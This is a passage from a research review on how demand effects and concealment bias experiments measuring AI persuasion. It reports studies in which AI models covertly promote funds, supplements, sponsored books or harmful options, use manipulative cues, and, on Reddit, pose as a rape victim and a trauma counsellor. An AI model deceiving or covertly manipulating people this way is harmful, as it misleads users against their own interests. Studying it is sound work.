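The effect of the weakest persuaders, ordinary Prolific users, gives a rough upper limit on demand effects. All participants in the persuasion groups knew that they were in a study, heard one side and answered the same question twice, so any demand effect from this procedure should be about equal in every group. The Prolific users moved opinion by 4.7 points and the AI by about 12.9, so demand effects of this kind could account for at most 36 per cent of the AI's effect. The true share is probably lower, because some of the 4.7 points is presumably real persuasion.

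In Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy beliefs, the AI had 35 per cent of its standard effect when it used no facts or reasoning, which gives almost the same upper limit.

However, a better persuader could also create a stronger demand effect. The AI wrote about 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the elite debaters, and long, confident messages may make it clearer which answer is expected. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of the coached debaters. They attribute this to a drop in factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. That is the more natural explanation, but the experiment cannot rule out a weaker demand cue. The ceiling would also be too low if clumsy human persuaders put some people off, since that would hide part of any demand effect in their group.

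### Effects that last

A participant who exaggerates to please a researcher has little reason to keep doing so weeks later. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average, compared with a group that discussed an unrelated topic. The effect showed no detectable decline after two months. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up the 2025 political experiments after one month, less than half of the original persuasive effect remained.

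*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up, in which 2,782 participants rated their policies again in September 2026, most of them about ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero.

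The researchers argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by participants saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear. This is a convincing argument that demand does not explain everything, but it does little to establish how much of the original effect was real. Genuine changes of opinion also fade, so the 11 points that were lost could have reflected sincere opinions when participants reported them.

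Changes may also have persisted because some returning participants, who were answering the same questions for the same researchers, wanted to appear consistent with their earlier answers. This is plausible after a few weeks, especially for a belief that participants described in their own words, but less so after ten months for a slider rating of a policy they had not chosen. If consistency were the whole explanation, participants should have kept about the same share of the change whether a human or the AI had persuaded them. They kept 5 per cent of the change produced by humans and 14 per cent of the change produced by the AI, but both figures are too uncertain for the difference to settle the question.

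### Donations

The last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured donations, which cost participants money, unlike moving a slider. The 2,888 participants each had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 of them talked with Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 talked with professional canvassers and 341 had a placebo conversation. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The researchers instructed the AI to explain concretely what individual donations achieve.

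People who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the placebo group (95 per cent confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0), and people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more (1.5 to 11.6). The AI's effect was more than three times as large. It persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. Someone who only wanted to satisfy the researchers could have donated a few pence, so the larger gifts are some evidence of real persuasion.

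The result rules out pure cheap talk, in which people claim a change that they would not pay for, but participants may still have donated to please the researchers. The researchers provided the bonus and, immediately after a conversation in favour of the charity, offered participants a chance to give it away. Using real money may protect against this less than it seems to. In three standard tasks, de Quidt and colleagues found that people did what the researchers wanted about as readily with real money as with hypothetical sums.

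Their results from the dictator game, in which a participant divides $1 between herself and a stranger, suggest how large demand effects could be. Telling people that the researchers expected them to give more raised the average gift from 31 to 38 cents. Asking them to give more as a favour raised it from 28 to 43 cents. The canvassers' effect is about as large as that of one sentence about the researchers' expectations, and the AI's effect is somewhat larger than that of an outright request.

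Gifts to a charity may be less sensitive to demand than gifts to a stranger. Winichakul and colleagues gave students $20 each and let them donate to a local food bank, with or without an equal contribution from the researchers. When the researchers made no request, this matching raised the amount the food bank received by $7.65. The increase was still $6.20 when they compared students whose gifts were matched but who were asked to give less with students whose gifts were not matched but who were asked to give more.

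Demand effects are less of a concern when comparing the AI with the canvassers than when comparing either with the placebo group. Participants in both groups heard an appeal for the same charity and then faced the same choice, so much of the demand effect should cancel out. The AI still raised 14.7 pence more than the canvassers (11.3 to 18.1). About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated. Persistence therefore cannot help separate real persuasion from demand.

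### Petitions and other political acts

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured behaviour with consequences outside the study. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI tried to persuade people to sign a real petition about an issue such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform or the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the AI not to reveal its aim. The comparison group talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling and then had the same opportunity to sign.

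To sign, participants had to open the petition page, enter their first and last names and email address, and agree to receive updates from the campaign. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. The AI increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

A participant could please the researchers just by saying she wanted to sign. Signing also meant giving her name to a campaign group and accepting its emails, so the result counts against the idea that people only report what researchers want to hear. But the signing page appeared during a paid study, right after a chatbot had urged her to sign, so completing it may have felt like part of the task.

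The first experiment included other outcomes too:

- Participants donated 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.
- They were 11.3 points more likely to keep the money they had raised with that organisation when they could redirect it to another charity.
- They made 2.3 more clicks in a tedious task, which had a limit of 100 clicks and earned the organisation three pence for each one.

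The effect on clicking was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. Orne's volunteers added up random digits for hours because an experimenter had asked them to, so participants who want to oblige the researchers should be especially willing to click. The AI's weak effect on clicking is therefore evidence against demand as the main cause of the other results, but only mild evidence, because people in the comparison group may also have clicked to oblige the researchers.

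### When attitudes and actions diverge

Hackenburg and colleagues also asked the petition participants how far they supported the petition, which makes it possible to compare attitudes and actions in the same people. The second experiment tested eight persuasion strategies, including emotional appeals, concrete plans for action and facts about the issue.

| Effect compared with the neutral conversation | Weakest strategy | Strongest strategy |
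|---|---|---|
| Support for the petition (SD) | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Signing the petition (percentage points) | 16.2 | 23.7 |

The strategies that changed attitudes most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies for increasing support but the least effective for increasing signing. The correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was 0.18 across the eight strategies and 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero, but with so few conditions, the tests could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

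The researchers interpret this as the difference between persuading people and mobilising them. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already did. This makes sense, since someone who already supports a petition needs a prompt to sign it rather than more evidence.

If participants had raised every answer out of a general wish to please, all eight strategies should have increased reported support, but the weakest hardly changed it. Any demand effect from simply talking to a persuasive chatbot must therefore have been small for attitudes in this experiment.

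The same reasoning is much less reassuring about petition signing. All eight strategies worked, and the weakest had about two thirds of the effect of the strongest. Mobilisation could produce this pattern, because a clear request may be most of what a supporter needs. Demand effects could also produce it, because every version of the AI asked for the same signature and participants could have complied for the same reason each time. Varying the strategy cannot separate the two explanations. Researchers could test them by sending participants the petition link a week later, apparently from the campaign, and comparing how many people sign.

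### How much demand could explain

Explicit requests give a rough idea of how large demand effects on attitudes could be. Asking Prolific participants for a favour moved their answers by 0.10 SD in the requested direction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's figures imply that one SD is about 25 points on the usual attitude scale, so the same shift would be about 2.5 points. That is a fifth of the 12.6 points they measured without a disclosure, and just over a quarter of the 9.4-point average that Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025. Results for the weakest human persuaders suggest that demand accounts for at most just over a third of the measured effect.

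These estimates depend on different assumptions but agree fairly well. Demand could plausibly explain up to about a third of the immediate change in attitudes. The real share is probably smaller, because researchers do not ordinarily ask participants for a favour. The share could be larger if people oblige a chatbot more readily than they follow written instructions. The strong requests on MTurk in 2016 and 2017 had about three times the effect of those on Prolific, and an effect of that size would explain more than half of the change.

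Donations and signatures leave more room for demand effects than slider ratings do, although they look like stronger evidence. The chatbot asked for a specific act, and the researchers offered a chance to perform it within minutes. One sentence from a researcher can raise a gift to a stranger by 7 to 15 cents in the dollar, and there is no comparable test for petitions in these experiments. The AI's lead over the canvassers is good evidence that it persuades people to give, but the full 21 pence or 20 percentage points may overstate what the same conversation would achieve if no researcher were watching.

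## Consented studies that conceal the manipulation

To limit both demand effects and resistance, researchers can use a cover story, a plausible but false account of the study's purpose. Four recent teams have used a cover story or something similar to hide an AI's aim.

### Invented funds, supplements and charities

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people from crowd-working websites, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. The persuader was Gemini 3 Pro. An ethics committee within Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work.

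In the finance experiments, participants read that they were beta testing an AI investment platform. They divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a risky one, discussed the choice with the model, then divided the money again. The model had a covert goal of steering them towards one fund. The researchers then gave participants a small bonus, $1 in the US, which they could keep or stake on their chosen strategy. A "Historical Market Replay" would supposedly decide whether the stake grew, but the funds did not exist and the replay never ran.

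The health experiments used a similar cover story about testing a health platform. Participants compared two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, and could later give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. In the policy experiments, the researchers claimed to be working with local civic groups. They offered participants a petition to sign and an invented charity to support, and barred them from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't look the charity up.

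The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group talked to a model instructed to use specific manipulative cues, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. A second group talked to a model that had the same covert goal but was instructed not to deceive or invent misinformation. The third group read information cards that also favoured one side. Comparing the first two groups with the third therefore measures what the AI adds to one-sided reading, which is less than its total effect. The comparison should also cancel some of the demand effect.

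The table shows the main results, calculated from the published counts. The "switched" rows include only people who started on the side opposite the one the model or cards promoted.

| Outcome | AI told to manipulate | AI given only the covert goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: switched funds | 65% | 62% | 35% |
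| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: switched supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The AI's advantage over the cards was largest in finance, where it also made people more willing to stake their bonus. In public policy, it changed more minds than the cards did and led to more petition signatures, but it had no statistically significant effect on donations. In health, only the model told to manipulate did better than the cards, and neither version had a detectable effect on what people paid or on whether they asked to consult an adviser. These results are averages across three countries, and participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

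The weak health results may be due as much to the cards as to the AI. The health cards, which contained fictional reviews from a focus group, were more persuasive than the cards in the other two subjects. Participants also found the model repetitive and unhelpful on health, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to its script.

### More manipulation, similar results

In the policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check every reply for eight manipulative cues. It found at least one cue in 8.8 per cent of replies from the model with only a covert goal and in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model told to manipulate. None of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between these two groups. Across all three subjects, the groups differed in 3 of 12 tests, two of them in health. The researchers did not count cues in the health conversations,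 so it is unclear whether extra manipulation explains those two differences.

The cue rates are approximate. The checking model was correct on about 95 per cent of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of a deliberately difficult set. The link between cues and persuasion was mixed. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the persuading model appealed to fear or guilt. These appeals may have backfired, or the model may have used them when a participant was already resisting.

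An AI with a hidden goal can therefore have much of its effect without sounding manipulative. The goal is easier to conceal when the model simply presents one side well, because participants have little to notice. But the experiments cannot show how much the concealment added, because the goal was hidden from every participant who talked to the AI.

### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, compared covert and disclosed persuasion. They recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose one title from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle books and expected to receive it. A computer randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw to be the sponsored ones, so sponsored books were no better than the others on average, and people choosing without influence would pick one about 20 per cent of the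 time.

| How participants shopped | What they knew about sponsorship | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | Nothing | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | Nothing | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | Nothing | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | That the chatbot would promote some books, and which ones | 55.5% |
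| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide its intent | Nothing | 40.7% |

A chatbot that tried to persuade people more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book, compared with one that only listed those books first. The five AI models in the experiment had similar effects. The models praised the sponsored books, but their success was more closely associated with describing the alternatives briefly or with discouraging caveats. A shopper would find this hard to notice without knowing how the chatbot would have described the same books honestly.

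Salvi and colleagues then offered participants a choice between their book and $1. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Participants could choose again after learning in the debriefing which books had sponsors. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by 1.2 points with the search engine.

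Salvi and colleagues consider the 5-point fall modest and point out that most people who had kept their book still kept it. However, the fall amounts to roughly one in seven of those people. It was just as large in the group that had seen the labels, although they had known about the sponsorship all along. They may have learned something new from the debriefing, which described the experiment as a study of AI manipulation. They may also have taken the dollar because that seemed the right response to being told that a chatbot had manipulated them, which would be a demand effect.

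The keep-or-cash choice also shows that little was at stake. The books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, but about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to keeping their book. It is probably easy to influence which book people choose when they value the books so little.

### Advice with a hidden incentive

The other two teams studied everyday advice. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for help with a realistic problem, such as loneliness or whether to start investing. The model had either a hidden harmful incentive, such as making a lonely person more dependent on AI, a hidden incentive to benefit the user, or no hidden incentive. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten turns.

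Giving the chatbot a hidden harmful incentive about doubled the odds that a participant's belief moved in the harmful direction (odds ratio 2.01). Beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, but this figure counts movement in either direction and includes participants whose chatbot had no hidden incentive, so it does not measure the effect of manipulation.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, told 233 participants that they were studying personalised AI help with decisions. Participants read hypothetical scenarios about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options before and after talking to GPT-4o, which either tried to help them or secretly promoted a harmful option. In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases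 with the manipulative model and 12.8 per cent with the helpful one. For purchases, the figures are 61.4 and 28.3 per cent in the results section but 62.3 and 35.8 per cent in the abstract, so the difference was about 26 to 33 percentage points. Giving the model a list of established manipulation strategies did not make it more successful.

### Covert and disclosed versions compared

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr provide the cleanest comparison of covert and disclosed persuasion. Disclosing the chatbot's intent halved its effect. The researchers chose policies on which earlier research had found relatively strong persuasion, so the difference in points between the two conditions may be smaller on other issues.

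The bookshop results point in the same direction but are much less clear. Sponsored books did slightly better without the warning and labels, by 5.7 percentage points, and the difference was not statistically significant. A rough 95 per cent interval from the published standard errors runs from 12.5 points lower with the labels to 1.1 points higher. The chatbot that only listed sponsored books first provides a baseline of 26.8 per cent, so the disclosure removed this share of the persuasive effect:

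(61.2 − 55.5) ÷ (61.2 − 26.8) = 0.17

If the baseline is exact, the interval allows a reduction of up to 36 per cent, well below the halving that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found. The comparison is also weaker than theirs because Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled version in February 2026, about three weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants.

The labels may also have given people less reason for distrust than the intent disclosure did. A shopper who learns that a book is sponsored may still expect to enjoy it, and she loses little if she is wrong. The models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

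In the last row of the bookshop table, covert persuasion did worse than disclosed persuasion, at 40.7 against 55.5 per cent, but telling the chatbot to hide its intent also changed its behaviour. It personalised its recommendations less and described the other books more fairly. These and other differences in its descriptions accounted for more than 90 per cent of the gap between this version and the one that persuaded without hiding its intent. Participants in both groups knew equally little about the sponsors, so the gap reflects the persuasiveness the chatbot lost by being subtle.

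This matters when researchers use a covert study to predict a real campaign. An operator can keep its aims secret without making the AI less persuasive, just as researchers can leave their aims off a consent form. But if the AI must also avoid arousing suspicion, it may have to give up some of its most effective behaviour. In the bookshop study, doing so reduced its advantage over the neutral chatbot by about 60 per cent.

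### Whether participants suspected anything

A cover story helps only if participants believe it. In the bookshop study, 22.3 per cent of participants whose chatbot tried to persuade them without disclosure said afterwards that they had perceived bias or promotion, compared with 14.6 per cent of those whose chatbot hid its intent. Most participants who perceived bias could identify books that the chatbot had promoted.

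The question may have missed many people who had noticed something. Salvi and colleagues scored participants on how accurately they named promoted books, giving zero to anyone who reported no bias. Participants who had read the warning and seen the labels averaged only 35.1 per cent, although the information had been on their screens. Some of them probably noticed the labels but did not regard labelled promotion as bias. Some people in the unlabelled group may also have recognised a sales pitch but thought it too ordinary to report.

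Suspicion biases a study when it comes from taking part in the study, but not when it comes from the chatbot's behaviour. A participant who becomes suspicious because she has signed a consent form is harder to persuade than a real target would be. If she becomes suspicious because the chatbot keeps praising the same book, a real target might notice that too, so her resistance belongs in the estimate. The published bookshop figures imply that about one in ten people perceived bias even when the chatbot or search engine only listed sponsored books first. That is a rough measure of background suspicion, so the rest of the suspicion in the persuasion group probably came from the chatbot's behaviour. Participants' comments in Sabour and colleagues' study fit this explanation. In the purchase scenarios, 13.2 per cent of people with the manipulative model and 28.9 per cent of those whose model had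 the list of strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with none of those who talked to the helpful model.

Recruitment and consent procedures may have made participants more suspicious from the start. Salvi and colleagues, like Ballot and colleagues in their conspiracy experiment, invited only Prolific users who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception. The consent form used by Shen and colleagues promised a full debriefing about the study's purpose, so a careful reader would know that the researchers were withholding something.

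Akbulut and colleagues published the questions they asked after the task, and none was about whether participants believed the beta-testing story. The closest item had participants rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the chatbot's main priority had been to help them make the best decision for themselves. Average agreement was about 3.8 in finance, 3.6 in public policy and 2.9 in health. The AI was also least persuasive in health, so distrust may have weakened its effect there. But participants would probably give the same low ratings if they had just heard a poor argument.

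Researchers could learn more by revealing the deception gradually. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), the consent form disclosed that participants would talk to a chatbot that mimics human behaviour but did not mention the chatbot's conversational strategies. The researchers revealed these in stages during an interview, which let them record what each participant believed before they learned more. Researchers could do the same in a persuasion study and report results separately for participants who had guessed the aim before the first hint.

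### What a cover story cannot hide

Even participants who fully believe a cover story know that they have joined a study, are talking to an AI and will be paid. In the finance experiments, participants staked only a bonus that the researchers had just given them, and they could lose at most half of it. If the stake was equally likely to double or halve, staking $1 would return $1.25 on average, so participants whom the AI persuaded to do so had not obviously made a mistake.

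Some of these differences from real life come from what participants know, and others from what researchers may do to them. I will call the first kind awareness limits and the second harm limits. To separate them, let *E*(*k*, *s*) be the average effect on people with knowledge *k* in a situation with stakes *s*. Leaving aside errors in what people report, the gap between a covert study and a serious real case is:

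*E*(cover story, mild) − *E*(unaware, serious) = [*E*(cover story, mild) − *E*(unaware, mild)] + [*E*(unaware, mild) − *E*(unaware, serious)]

The first bracket is the awareness limit, which better concealment can shrink. The second is the harm limit, which would remain even if nobody suspected a study.

Studies can limit harm by restricting who takes part as well as what participants can lose. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition, although their scenarios included choosing a weight-loss medication and coping with low self-esteem. Participants with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful purchase. This correlation is weak evidence that the exclusions removed some of the people who are easiest to manipulate.

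Consented studies also restrict how adversarial the AI can be. Akbulut and colleagues ran extra conversations in which another language model played the participant, partly so that they could make Gemini more adversarial than was acceptable with people. When told to manipulate, Gemini used a manipulative cue in 64.5 per cent of its replies, about twice the rate with real participants. Some of that difference is probably because simulated participants behave differently from real ones.

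Shen and colleagues avoided subjects such as self-harm and illegal activity, and they warn that their data may underestimate manipulation when more is at stake. This is plausible for people in crisis, but higher stakes can also make people more careful. People are probably more likely to check a chatbot's claims when choosing a pension than when choosing a free e-book. A study that limits the risk of harm could therefore overestimate how much the same conversation would affect a serious decision.

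All four teams measured the effects of short interactions. The median participant finished the whole bookshop study in about 11 minutes, and Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings they did not test. Ethical limits partly explain why the interactions were short, since an ethics board would hesitate to let a chatbot win a lonely person's trust for months and then exploit it. But cost also keeps studies short, and a later field experiment tested undisclosed persuasion over eight weeks.

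Concealment can introduce its own errors, because the features that protect the cover story probably make the AI look more persuasive than it would be elsewhere. Participants in the policy experiments could not leave the browser window to check a claim, and those in the bookshop study were told not to search the web for the books, whereas people targeted outside a study can do both. Invented funds and supplements have no reputation, so participants started with weaker preferences than most people have about real products.

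### How much of the bias concealment removes

Researchers who hide the AI's aim until the debriefing can reasonably hope to avoid most of the bias that comes from disclosing intent, because a good cover story gives participants no warning.

Residual suspicion probably does limited damage. Let *q* be the share of participants who see through the concealment, and suppose that doing so halves the effect on them, as the intent disclosure did in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. The study then measures this share of the effect on people who suspect nothing:

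1 − *q* ÷ 2

With the 22.3 per cent who perceived bias in the bookshop, the study would underestimate that effect by 11 per cent. If the question identified only half of those who noticed, the underestimate would be about a fifth. The true underestimate would be smaller in both cases, because some real targets would become suspicious too.

The effect of study awareness is unknown because every participant in these experiments had agreed to take part in research. The claim that concealment removes most of the total bias therefore assumes that this effect is small. Researchers can test that assumption only with people who do not know they are being studied.

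## Comparisons with people who did not know they were being studied

To measure how knowing about a study affects persuasion, researchers would need two similar groups who face the same AI, only one of which knows about the study. No published experiment on AI persuasion seems to have both groups. The available evidence comes from medicine, email security, telephone sales and two experiments in which an AI posed as a person, and most of it lacks one of the two groups.

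### The Hawthorne effect

The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour that comes from taking part in research. It is named after a factory near Chicago where, between 1924 and 1933, output rose among workers whom managers supervised closely as part of a research programme. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 studies designed to detect such an effect, all but one in the health sciences. Twelve reported statistically significant evidence of some effect.

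Fourteen of the studies had a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone took a screening test. In these studies, research participation raised the odds of the behaviour by 17 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 6 to 30), which would raise a rate of 50 per cent to 54 per cent. In the five randomised trials among them, the odds rose by only 6 per cent, a result consistent with no effect (confidence interval −2 to 14).

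Results varied widely between studies. In one hospital, intensive care staff used hand rub 29 per cent of the time it was called for when they did not know they were being watched, and 45 per cent when they did. Paediatricians prescribed antibiotics for viral illnesses, which antibiotics cannot treat, in 46 per cent of unobserved cases and 17 per cent of observed ones. Neither comparison was randomised, and in both, the professionals knew what they ought to do. Three other studies of health professionals, which had control groups, found no effect. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there is no single Hawthorne effect and that little is certain about how large such effects are or what conditions produce them.

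Many of the studies also combined awareness of being studied with something else, such as answering questions about one's drinking. The cleanest test in the review is a randomised trial with academic peer reviewers, of whom 149 knew they were in a study and 316 did not. Their task, assessing a manuscript, is at least closer to weighing an argument than handwashing is. The quality of their reviews did not differ between the two groups.

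But even a precise estimate of the Hawthorne effect would not give the bias in a persuasion study. Let *A* be the average final rating among people aware of the study and *U* the average among people unaware of it, with 1 for those who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for the comparison group. The bias from study awareness is:

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*U*₁ − *U*₀) = (*A*₁ − *U*₁) − (*A*₀ − *U*₀)

Hawthorne studies mostly estimate how being studied affects people whom nobody is trying to persuade. That effect can be large without biasing the estimated effect of persuasion, as when awareness raises everyone's rating by five points. The bias could also be large when the Hawthorne effect is zero, if awareness changes nothing in the comparison group but makes people suspicious of the chatbot.

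Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues had tested whether posters and pamphlets in doctors' waiting rooms increased flu vaccination. Uptake rose in both groups of the trial while public health data showed a decrease, so in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (2022) they asked whether the trial itself had caused the rise. If the trial raised uptake equally in both groups, the estimate of the posters' effect would still be sound, unless the trial had already persuaded the people whom a poster would have persuaded. In that case, the estimate would be too low.

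The effect of awareness may also wear off. In one outpatient study in the Hawthorne review, patients reported care that was 13 per cent better when researchers sat in on consultations, but the improvement disappeared after 10 to 15 consultations. A participant in a single ten-minute chat has no time to get used to being studied.

### Phishing tests

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. They are closer to manipulation by an AI than anything in the Hawthorne review, because they work best on people who are not on their guard. In *Phishing for the Truth*, Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2013) asked 117 people to role-play someone handling 50 emails, some of them phishing. They told only half the participants that the study was about phishing.

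The informed half handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer over their decisions. Parsons and colleagues found that these participants were better at telling phishing emails from real ones, rather than more suspicious of every email, which would have led them to reject more real messages too. If the same is true of persuasion, participants who know what a study is about will resist bad arguments more than good ones. Consented studies would then understate the effect of manipulation more than the effect of honest persuasion.

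However, all 117 people knew they were in a study. The groups differed in whether they knew what it was testing, so the experiment does not isolate study awareness. The uninformed group may also have been more or less careful than people are at work, since the inbox was not theirs and they had nothing to lose.

Evidence from other samples is limited. *Why do some people manage phishing e‐mails better than others?* also reports that informed participants did better, but in a very similar role play with university students. It does not claim to measure how vulnerable people really are. *The design of phishing studies* appears to report the same experiment, with the same number of participants, so it is not a replication. In a later test with shopping advertisements on Instagram, alerting people to phishing beforehand made no detectable difference.

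Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of a partner company during their normal work over 15 months, and recorded who clicked and who went on to do something dangerous, such as submitting a password. This is much closer to a real attack, but there was no matched group who knew which emails were tests. Click rates from a laboratory study would not be an adequate substitute for that group. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing* reports that some types of scam are orders of magnitude more successful than others, so a difference between two studies may reflect the emails they used rather than what people knew.

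### Sales calls from a chatbot

In the label experiments inside surveys, telling people they were dealing with an AI changed persuasion by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), an older experiment on real customers, found a much larger effect. It used data from more than 6,000 customers of a financial services company, who received highly structured sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. It also randomly varied whether and when the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot. The customers had not volunteered for a study, and nothing about a sales call would have suggested they were in one.

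The chatbot sold about four times as much as some of the human staff when it did not disclose that it was a chatbot. Disclosing this before the customer decided reduced purchases by more than 79.7 per cent, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

The fall could have come from customers who hung up or from customers who listened and were not convinced. If those who stayed were otherwise like those who left, then:

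relative sales = share who stayed × relative sales among those who stayed

Sales with disclosure were about 20 per cent of sales without it. If disclosure made half of the customers hang up, the chatbot kept only about 40 per cent of its effect on the rest (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). If it made 80 per cent hang up, the chatbot was as persuasive to those who stayed on the line as it was without disclosure.

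The published findings support more than one explanation for the effect of disclosure. Luo and colleagues report that customers saw the disclosed chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, which suggests that it persuaded them less. Disclosure had a smaller negative effect when it came later in the call. This could be because early disclosure led people to hang up, or because customers told later had already made up their minds.

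Either way, a survey that pays participants to stay to the end would miss any sales lost because customers hung up.

The 80 per cent figure is now mainly of historical interest. The calls followed a fixed structure and took place years before people could hold an open-ended conversation with an LLM. Customers with more experience of AI reacted less to the disclosure, and people now have far more of that experience. The experiment also could not measure the effect of study awareness, since none of the customers knew about the research.

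### Undisclosed AI on Reddit

The best-known experiment on people who did not know they were being studied took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, even partly, they can publicly award it a "delta".

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft by University of Zurich researchers, describes how they secretly posted AI-written replies between November 2024 and March 2025. They selected posts that a model could answer without recent news and randomly assigned each one to one of three versions of the AI. The AI wrote 16 replies to each post, another model picked the best through a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content. The researchers delayed each reply by at least ten minutes so the timing would look human.

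| Who wrote the reply | Share of replies that earned a delta (95 per cent confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| AI that received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed from earlier posts | 18% (13 to 25) |
| AI that received only the post | 17% (12 to 23) |
| AI trained on earlier replies that had earned deltas | 9% (5 to 14) |
| Human users | 3% (2 to 3) |

Guessing people's personal details from their posts, one of the most criticised parts of the experiment, made almost no difference to the AI's success.

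The comparison with human users is much weaker than the gap suggests. The researchers randomly assigned posts to different versions of the AI, but did not randomly assign them to AI or human replies. The human figure is an average across the forum, including hasty, low-effort replies, while each AI reply had been chosen over 15 others. To allow for this, the researchers also ranked the AI against individual users, and the personalised version came in the top 2 per cent even among people with a long record of deltas. That is impressive, but those users had chosen which posts to answer, and the AI had not answered the same ones.

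Another problem is that the researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because people had deleted the rest. If none of the replies to deleted posts would have earned a delta, and deletions were equally common for each version, the personalised AI's success rate would fall from 18 per cent to about 8 per cent. That would still be well above the human average, though the true gap also depends on how deleted posts were counted in that average.

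Even the number of comments posted in the experiment is uncertain. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive, released after the experiment became public, of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. The first news report, 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, reported more than 1,700 comments.

A delta is also hard to compare with a rating on a 100-point scale. Giving one takes little effort and is partly a courtesy to someone who argued well, and nobody checked whether the person still held the new view a week later. However, posters did not know about the researchers and could not have been trying to please them, so this kind of demand effect cannot explain the result.

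The posters knew that anyone replying directly would try to change their minds, because they had asked for counterarguments and the forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge the poster's view. The experiment therefore concealed the study and the AI's identity but not the intent to persuade. Someone who invites counterarguments is probably easier to persuade than someone who encounters a persuasive chatbot while looking for a recipe.

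The AI also had more freedom to lie than AIs have in most consented studies. Jaidka and Ahmed found that it claimed an identity for itself in 43 per cent of comments and appealed to personal experience in 65 per cent. It posed as a rape victim, as a trauma counsellor and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. If it was more persuasive than an honest chatbot in a survey, that could be because of these lies rather than because people didn't know they were being studied.

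### The dispute over consent

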